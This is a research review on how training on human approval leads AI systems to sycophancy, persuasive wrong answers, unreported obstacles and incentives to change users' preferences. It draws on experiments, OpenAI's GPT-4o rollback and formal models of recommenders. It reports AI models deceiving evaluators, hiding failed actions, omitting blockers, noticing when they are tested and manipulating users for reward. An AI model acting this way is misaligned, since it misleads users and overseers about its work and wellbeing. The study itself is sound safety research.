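Williams and colleagues gave one of the therapy assistants a private scratchpad and told it to keep questioning its own motives before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). But when asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the same assistant said it never is. The team acknowledges that the scratchpad may not reflect what produced the replies, and they had to prompt the model very forcefully to get detailed justifications. Even so, the mismatch between the assistant's general answer and its advice means that a developer can't rely on a model's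 stated principles to find out how it treats a particular group of users.

### The objection that the users were not real

Language models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some users gameable. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a response that encouraged them to relapse. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-up is also artificial. The booking tool always fails, and a simulated user who takes the harmful action has a good experience and gives higher ratings afterwards.

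Their main reply is that the result requires only a few per cent of users to reward harmful replies in some situations. Training can find those users, whatever everyone else does. They add that running the experiment on vulnerable people would be expensive and probably unethical. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a concurrent experiment with real evaluators. In their view, evaluators should be harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

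The argument about small minorities is convincing on its own point, but real feedback is also much sparser than simulated feedback. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas in Meta's data only about one message in a thousand got a heart. At that rate, a million messages would get only about 20 hearts from a 2% minority. The number of users makes up for some of this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 2% of them would be 10 million people. It is still unknown whether training could pick out such a rare pattern among all the other reasons people have for rating a reply, and the simulations can't settle this.

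### Real evaluators and wrong answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where they could check whether the model was right. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

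For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward built from earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model for coding. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

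The team then recruited 35 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Each group judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. The readers had 3 minutes per question and the students had 10 minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
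|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

One can use the first two columns to work out where the extra approval came from. Every accepted output is either right or wrong, and every error is either a wrong output accepted or a right one rejected. It follows that

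change in the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2.

If correctness had stayed exactly the same, this share would have risen by about 14.4 points in programming, so practically all of the added approval there went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward the figure is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the reward from earlier verdicts it is 10.8 points, more than the whole rise in approval, which means that evaluators also accepted fewer right answers than before. (Each point of real improvement in correctness would take half a point off these estimates.)

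The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

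The programming result is less surprising because the team designed the reward to copy the evaluators' shortcut. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence about ordinary practice, since developers widely use such votes and nobody designed this reward to be exploitable. The models in that experiment trained against a reward model and never received ratings from the 35 readers, yet the readers fell for their arguments too. At least some of what the models learned to exploit was therefore a weakness in human judgement as well as in the reward model.

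The time limits matter a lot, however. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in 3 minutes the evaluators could only search for the relevant passages. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. With an hour per rating, they might have caught many of the false arguments, though few companies would pay for that much time.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. An earlier team had used this technique to detect flawed programs from a model with a deliberate backdoor, with almost perfect results. It did no better than chance on the errors that ordinary RLHF had made persuasive. Success at catching planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a method will catch unintended misleading behaviour.

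Later evidence from deployed assistants has been less extreme than the simulations. Meta's 2025 trial, which rewarded a model for responses predicted to get heart reactions from users, produced nothing like the therapy transcripts, perhaps because the reward also included helpfulness and safety scores. But the published results were averages over all users, which could hide serious harm to 2% of them.

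### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In a more serious case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

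The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but only the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

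This is weaker evidence about cause than either experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison without the ratings. It's much better evidence about testing, because a leading developer put the update through a full review and still released it to the public.

The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. A trial with a small number of users also went well. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were also part of the training reward, so the trial was close to useless for detecting a model that had learned to win approval without helping, because such a model would be expected to do well in it.

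Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their impressions because the numbers were favourable and users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes affect how OpenAI checks a finished model. The company also said it would refine its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it did not promise in either post to stop using ratings as a reward, and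 in the longer one it described them as often useful.

### Unreported obstacles in 2026

Current models still leave out things that users would want to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

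OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour called "Blocker Deception". The similar scores on the other tests may not be very reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested.

An agent that doesn't mention a missing file behaves much like the simulated booking assistant that ignored a failed booking. In the simulation, low ratings for admitting the error caused this behaviour. OpenAI's summary of its findings doesn't give a cause for the newer omissions, and human approval is only one of several possibilities. An automatic grader that checks only whether a report seems complete could also reward leaving out the problem. To find the cause, OpenAI would need to train versions of the model with and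 without each reward and compare how often they report what went wrong.

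## When changing the person earns more than serving them

The simulated users who rewarded the therapy assistant for indulging them kept the same standards throughout training. Real users' standards may change, and a system can sometimes earn more approval by changing people than by serving them as they are.

### A decision process with a changing judge

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes a state s and takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the transition. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

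The reward function of an MDP never changes. To represent a person whose judgement does, Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states θ of the person;
- A, the system's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns s and θ into s′ and θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each θ.

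The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from the person in state θ. A passing craving or a false belief can therefore look like a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues would rather distinguish these from real changes of preference, but doubt that anyone can do so reliably.

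Since one transition rule covers both s and θ, an action can change the world and the person together. The same event can also have several scores, because R_θ may differ from one θ to another. Developers must therefore settle whose score counts at each step. If they collect clicks or ratings as they come in, they have already chosen the person as he or she is at that moment, and the system's total is

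U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , with H terms in all.

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising it. (They compare it with seven other objectives, all of which have drawbacks.)

### What counts as influence

People's preferences change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy π_noop that always does nothing. Under any policy, each possible sequence of cognitive states has some probability, and a policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

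P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. If at least one of these policies does not influence the person, there is no such incentive, because the system can get the full reward without influence.

This definition is broad enough to include influence that earns the system nothing. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change its users. The objective then creates an influence incentive, even though changing the users doesn't increase the reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrower notion, which requires the influence to be a way for the system's actions to affect its reward. The broader definition usefully includes harmful side effects, but it also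 covers the influence of a good teacher.

The baseline can be hard to specify. A news feed has to show something, and it isn't obvious which selection of articles counts as doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has a single state of the world and a user named Bob, who starts out strongly opposed to conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him go back to his original outlook. Bob rates the content −100 when he has his original outlook and +100 after he has been converted.

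Doing nothing earns 10 from the original Bob and −100 from the converted Bob. In an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but object to influencing Bob, although the numbers are the same.

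Bob still has his original outlook when the system first shows him the content, so the first showing scores −100. Every later one scores +100 as long as the system keeps going. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1),

and doing nothing earns 10H.

| Steps | Show the content every time | The same showings, scored by the original Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
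| 3 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 100 |

Over two steps, influence earns a total of zero, while doing nothing earns 20. At any horizon of three or more steps, influence earns more than doing nothing, and no mixture of the two actions beats showing the content every time, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

Over ten steps, measured approval is 700 points higher than if the system had done nothing. By Bob's original standard, the result is 1,100 points worse. The 1,800-point difference comes from the change in Bob, who scored nine of the ten showings 200 points higher each than he would have before.

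### Why adding up approval rewards influence

When developers score a system by adding up Bob's approval at each moment, the system can raise its total by changing his opinions. An action gets credit for all its later effects, including higher scores from a person it has changed. Compared with doing nothing, converting Bob loses 110 points once and gains 90 points at each later step. Over H steps, it earns a higher total when 90(H − 1) is more than 110, even if the content doesn't improve.

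The system can have an incentive to influence a person who would rather it did nothing, both before and after the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the changed person gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both prefer inaction, but the changed person gives higher scores for either action, and does so only while the influence continues. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185.

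The argument that the system should convert Bob because the converted Bob is happier assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, and the example of the generous marker shows why this is doubtful. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the original Bob lowered his score below −100 because the change will last for years, the converted Bob could raise his own scores to protect his new outlook, and the two would go on outbidding each other. This doesn't prove that adding up approval is always wrong, but the result depends on how two versions of a person are compared, and developers can't work that out from clicks alone.

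### What happens at long horizons

Bob is a made-up case, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. It applies to any finite DR-MDP that meets four conditions:

- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one.
- Every action has a definite outcome, with no element of chance.
- The system can change the person only by taking a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
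- The change is permanent.

Consider the average real-time reward per step over unlimited time. Suppose some policy can get a higher average from the changed person than any policy could get by leaving the person alone, by more than some ε > 0. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof uses a policy that reaches the critical state as quickly as possible, changes the person, and collects the higher average from then on. The steps before the change may score very badly, but their number is fixed, so their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon H grows. Once H is large enough, this policy scores more than εH points above every policy that leaves the person alone, so none of those can be the best.

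The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he returns to his original outlook whenever the system does nothing. The direct calculation still covers his case. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with long-run averages of 100 and 10.

The horizon needed to make influence worthwhile might be longer than anyone uses a product. If changing someone lost the system 1,000 points and then gained it one point per step, it would need more than 1,000 steps to make a net gain. Developers also often discount later rewards, multiplying their weight by a factor γ for each step into the future. With no fixed end, converting Bob increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above 0.55, so a system would convert him at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5.

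The theorem also assumes that the changed person gives higher scores in the long run. Whether real people would is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the kind of change.

### Why short horizons are no cure

If converting Bob to conspiracy theories only yields a higher score after three steps, training the system to consider only the present step keeps it from converting him. The system can still influence him if he already believes in conspiracy theories when he signs up. Showing him more of them now scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100, so the system keeps showing them. This keeps him from returning to his other outlook, which he would have done without the system.

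Some influence increases reward only in the short term. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets a strong response at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. As an invented example, suppose a trusting user gives ordinary news 2 points and clickbait 3. After one piece of clickbait, the user loses trust for good and gives news 1 point and clickbait none. A system that considers one visit at a time starts with clickbait and earns 12 points over ten visits. Showing news every time earns 20. A system that plans all ten visits together earns 21 by showing news nine times and clickbait on the last visit, when the loss of trust can't lower any later scores.

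Some researchers had recommended short horizons as a way of avoiding influence incentives, while others had found cases where a longer horizon helped. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- More kinds of influence become possible. A recommender can't get someone addicted in one step, and a system can't learn a strategy that takes more steps than its horizon.
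- Influence has longer to repay its initial cost, as with Bob.
- Long-term costs start to count, as with clickbait.

The three can combine. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. At 5 steps it has earned 4 points and doing nothing has earned 5, and by 16 steps the falling rewards have erased its lead.

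A developer who changes the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, with some success. But a horizon long enough to show the drawbacks of clickbait might also be long enough to reward habit-forming recommendations.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It makes one choice at a time, but session watch time also depends on its later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that developers who repeatedly deploy such a system, collect new data and retrain the predictor are in effect doing reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions, the system approaches the best policy for the whole session. Real predictions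 have errors, users change in the meantime, and platforms filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how closely actual recommenders approach that policy.

### Whether a system would find such strategies

One objection is that these concerns apply only if the system can change people and discovers that doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this in their 2023 paper. They note that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, and that limited data, too little training or a small model can prevent a system from acting on an incentive that does exist.

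If each showing has only a 1% chance of converting Bob, and a failed attempt leaves him as he was, trying to convert him yields more reward than serving him only when at least 124 steps remain. If a showing is certain to convert him, three steps are enough. Weaker influence therefore means that more steps must remain before there is an incentive to change him, and a short horizon may remove that incentive completely.

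Whether a system discovers that changing a person yields more reward depends on whether it has to lose reward first. The first time a learner that knows nothing about Bob shows him conspiracy content, it receives only a score of −100. If it shows this content at random one step in ten, it will show it three times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. That is rare for one user, but it would happen about a thousand times on a platform with a million users like Bob. When small changes increase reward immediately, as they did for the simulated therapy assistant, the system doesn't need to hit on such a sequence by chance.

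Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested how the training method affects discovery. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes its own future inputs, for instance by changing its users. The paper distinguishes between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued, which the objection tends to conflate. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

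They built simple tests in which any learner would pursue a revealed incentive. One was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, with the learner playing against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more at the current step but lowered the next reward by a full point. They set the learner to maximise only its current reward (γ = 0), so it was supposed to defect. A learner that mostly cooperated failed the test, because it was giving up current reward for better conditions later.

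In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner failed if it made a worse guess now so that later predictions would be easier.

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then failed often, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward hadn't changed, and each learner still optimised only for the current step. But learners that had earlier made their own situation easier tended to score well at selection time, so their behaviour spread.

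A single learner could also fail without selection. When it used a common method called Q-learning, 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. The learner seldom changed its move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation in its experience, and it overestimated the value of cooperating. This happened only from a starting point the researchers had chosen for the purpose.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article at the top always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. They ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using 20 copies of the network in each run.

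With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner. Users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. Since better predictors might change users more regardless of how they were trained, the team also compared networks with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training when accuracy was low, and caused more only when accuracy was above 60%.

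The experiment gives little evidence of how much real news sites change their readers. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The main pattern also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users could change faster than their interests. The experiment does show that changing the training method can increase drift even when the measure of success stays the same. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is also selecting among learners, which might have a similar effect, though the team didn't test this.

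The 60% threshold supports part of the objection, since the weaker predictors did not exploit the incentive. It also means that if a weaker model showed no sign of influencing its users, a developer can't assume a stronger one will behave the same way. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question whether recommenders already in use that were trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

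## How far AI systems move human judgement in experiments

Whether a system gains by changing people, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, depends partly on how easily they change. Researchers have begun to measure how much people's judgements change, usually after a few minutes with a chatbot. Their results seem contradictory because the experiments compared different things.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it was fine to leave a sibling off the guest list for a party, and the assistant says yes. The person's answer may change, if they repeat what the assistant said without much thought. Their belief may change, so that a week later they still see no reason to apologise. Or their standard may change, so that they start to judge all such exclusions more leniently, including ones they have never mentioned to an assistant. Only a changed standard counts as drift,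 and it is the hardest of the three to measure because researchers have to test people on cases the assistant did not discuss.

### Approval of what users have done

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people. They collected requests for personal advice, Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They then counted how many of the replies that gave an explicit verdict approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

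| Material | Models' approval, on average | People's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements of potentially harmful actions | 47% | No figure |

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Despite the wording, this is a difference in percentage points. For the advice requests, the paper gives a gap of 48%. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the underlying rates. People approved in 39.1% of explicit verdicts and the 11 models in 87.4% on average, which is 48 points more, or well over twice as often. For the Reddit posts, a ratio would be meaningless because the human rate is zero. The Decoder also reads the paper's chart in percentage points, with models 38 to 55 points above people. *ELEPHANT*,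 a benchmark for the same kind of sycophancy, reports a similar gap of 45 percentage points. The 49 may be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

These rates leave out replies that gave no explicit verdict, which made up 57% to 86% of replies to the advice requests, depending on the model, and 69% of the human replies. When the team counted explicit approval as a share of all replies, nine of the models still approved far more often than people did, but Qwen and Mistral-7B did not. The human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

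The team then ran three experiments on how approval affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received approval and those who received disapproval.

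| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly tone nor the label made a significant difference to these ratings, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined conflicts, and about 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

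After the live chats, people rated the approving assistant's replies 9% higher for quality than others rated the disapproving assistant's. They also trusted it 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. This shows that people like approval when they first receive it, but it isn't evidence that their tastes changed, because nobody rated the same reply before and after.

A belief about one event changed, along with some stated intentions, and the team measured both within minutes. In the live experiment, the change wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which either side might have a point.

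A larger problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic assistant only with a disapproving one, which was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no group with a neutral assistant and no group without an assistant. The researchers acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how much people's judgements differ between approval and disapproval, but not how someone who consults a sycophantic assistant differs from someone who consults nobody.

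### Decisions with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing comparison and found that a sycophantic assistant made people less extreme. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists had used in earlier research. In one, participants decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing the money doubles on the way but has a 10% chance of getting lost. Others involve savings, investments, taxes, forecasts or support for a public policy. Participants could earn real money in 24 of the 30.

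Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to choose immediately, talk for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, or talk with an assistant told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and every participant went through all three conditions over the hour.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the user's existing leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised did so. The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary in each task.

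| Before the decision | Considerations that support the user's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic assistant | 77% | 1.00 |

Chatting with the ordinary assistant for three minutes closed about a fifth of the gap, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap after chatting with the more sycophantic assistant was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chat.

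The narrowing was widespread but small. It appeared in 25 of the 30 tasks and was at least marginally significant in ten of those. Only one task, which measured how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant widening. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The preceding survey questions were about sycophancy, which may have encouraged that prediction.

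A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, but in the other tasks it may have drawn everyone towards its own opinion. Compared with having no assistant, which is the baseline in Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, the ordinary assistant influenced people's choices more on average than the flattering one did.

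The team also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations overall, and this slant has shown no significant trend since 2024. So the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured in 2025 is probably still common, at least in a broad sense.

### How both results can hold

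In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who received approval from an assistant averaged about 5.2 on the scale of being in the right, and people who received disapproval averaged about 4.2. The data don't show how much each assistant moved its users, because we don't know what people who had talked to nobody would have averaged. If that average were 4.7, each assistant would have moved its users by half a point. If it were 5.4, even the approving assistant would have made people slightly less sure they were in the right, and the disapproving one would account for the whole difference.

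The two teams agree where they made a similar comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant left opposite-leaning people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. So among people who consult an AI, one that agrees with them more keeps them closer to their original views. The teams seem to conflict on the effect of consulting a sycophantic AI compared with not consulting one, but only Conlon and Schwardmann measured that.

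The conversations also differed in how one-sided they were. Cheng and colleagues' approving assistant mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant gave 38% of its considerations to the other side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap narrowed less when more of the considerations were supportive, by about 0.011 standard deviations for each extra percentage point. If that trend continued well beyond the data, a chat would have no effect at about 80% support, and at 100% it would widen the gap by some 0.2 standard deviations compared with no chat. A completely one-sided assistant might therefore push people apart, even in these tasks.

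Users may get an approving assistant when they ask about their own quarrels. When Cheng and colleagues gave the live conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models approved about as often as the assistant instructed to approve. An assistant advising on an investment can bring up facts the user has overlooked, but one advising on a quarrel has only the user's side of the story.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between subjective and objective ones, which counts against this explanation. But their moral tasks were about sharing money, honesty in a game or the worth of a policy. People have a stronger motive to accept approval when they are judging something they have already done to a friend, and none of the tasks involved that.

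The outcomes differ too. People can make a more moderate choice and still feel surer of it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary assistant made people more confident that they had chosen well, but did not significantly change their confidence in the direction they had been leaning.

The researchers' explanation is that people learn something from the advice and allow for its slant. The gap narrowed more when the assistant raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts, while the length of the conversation made no difference. It also narrowed more for people who use AI at least weekly. This would make sense if experience teaches users how much to discount the advice, although frequent users may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, a model that slowly became more agreeable might do less harm than one that changed suddenly, because users would adjust.

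In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues counted how often participants described the assistant as objective or unbiased. Participants did so in 7% of reflections on the approving assistant and 8% of reflections on the disapproving one, so there was no sign that they noticed the approving assistant's bias.

### When ordinary assistants help and when they don't

Experiments on politics had results similar to Conlon and Schwardmann's. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three of them. In the first, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control, some with an unmodified GPT-4o and some with a version told to validate their views. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, who cite the work by its lead author, Rathje, the standard models did not change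 attitudes, but the explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones sometimes did.

Chatbots can also moderate people's opinions if developers set them up to disagree with them. In two experiments with 1,035 participants, chatbots argued against each person's most polarised political views, and those views became significantly less extreme (Hruschka and Appel, 2026, *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*).

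An ordinary assistant did much worse in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Its 557 participants attempted a version of a classic puzzle in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to work out the rule. In the original, the rule is "any increasing numbers". People tend to suspect something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test only examples that fit their guess. Those examples always pass, so they become more confident and never find the real rule.

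Participants who worked with an unmodified model discovered the rule about as rarely as those who worked with a model told to be sycophantic, and they became about as overconfident. People discovered the rule five times as often when the feedback came from an unbiased sample of examples that fit it.

This is a changed belief, and it is demonstrably wrong. The result also suggests a limit to Conlon and Schwardmann's optimism. Their participants benefited because the assistant gave them evidence against their first idea. In the number puzzle, the useful information is an example that the user's guess rules out. An assistant that builds on the guess won't supply one, so people can't correct for its slant by discounting what it says.

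### What people enjoy and what makes them think

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) on how people experience agreement and disagreement. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

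People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was similar to the affirming one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how hard they thought.

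The length and depth of the messages are better evidence than the feeling of having learned, because people may feel they learned something from an argument whether or not they did. But people usually have to write more to defend a point when challenged, so they can write longer messages without changing their view. The experiment measured effort and enjoyment during one conversation, not whether anyone's beliefs or standards changed.

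A much smaller study gives some reason to think the effort matters. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026), 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with sycophantic assistants and with a neutral one, the comparison missing from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Sycophantic replies made people more confident but less open-minded. Neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but then led to more flexible thinking. Participants said they felt supported by the sycophantic assistants but found those conversations unproductive.

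Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again for a later task, a choice that took effect for some of them. These differences are very small, but they all favour the ordinary assistant. This is some evidence against the view that people simply enjoy agreement. If they did, a system trained on their approval would become more and more agreeable.

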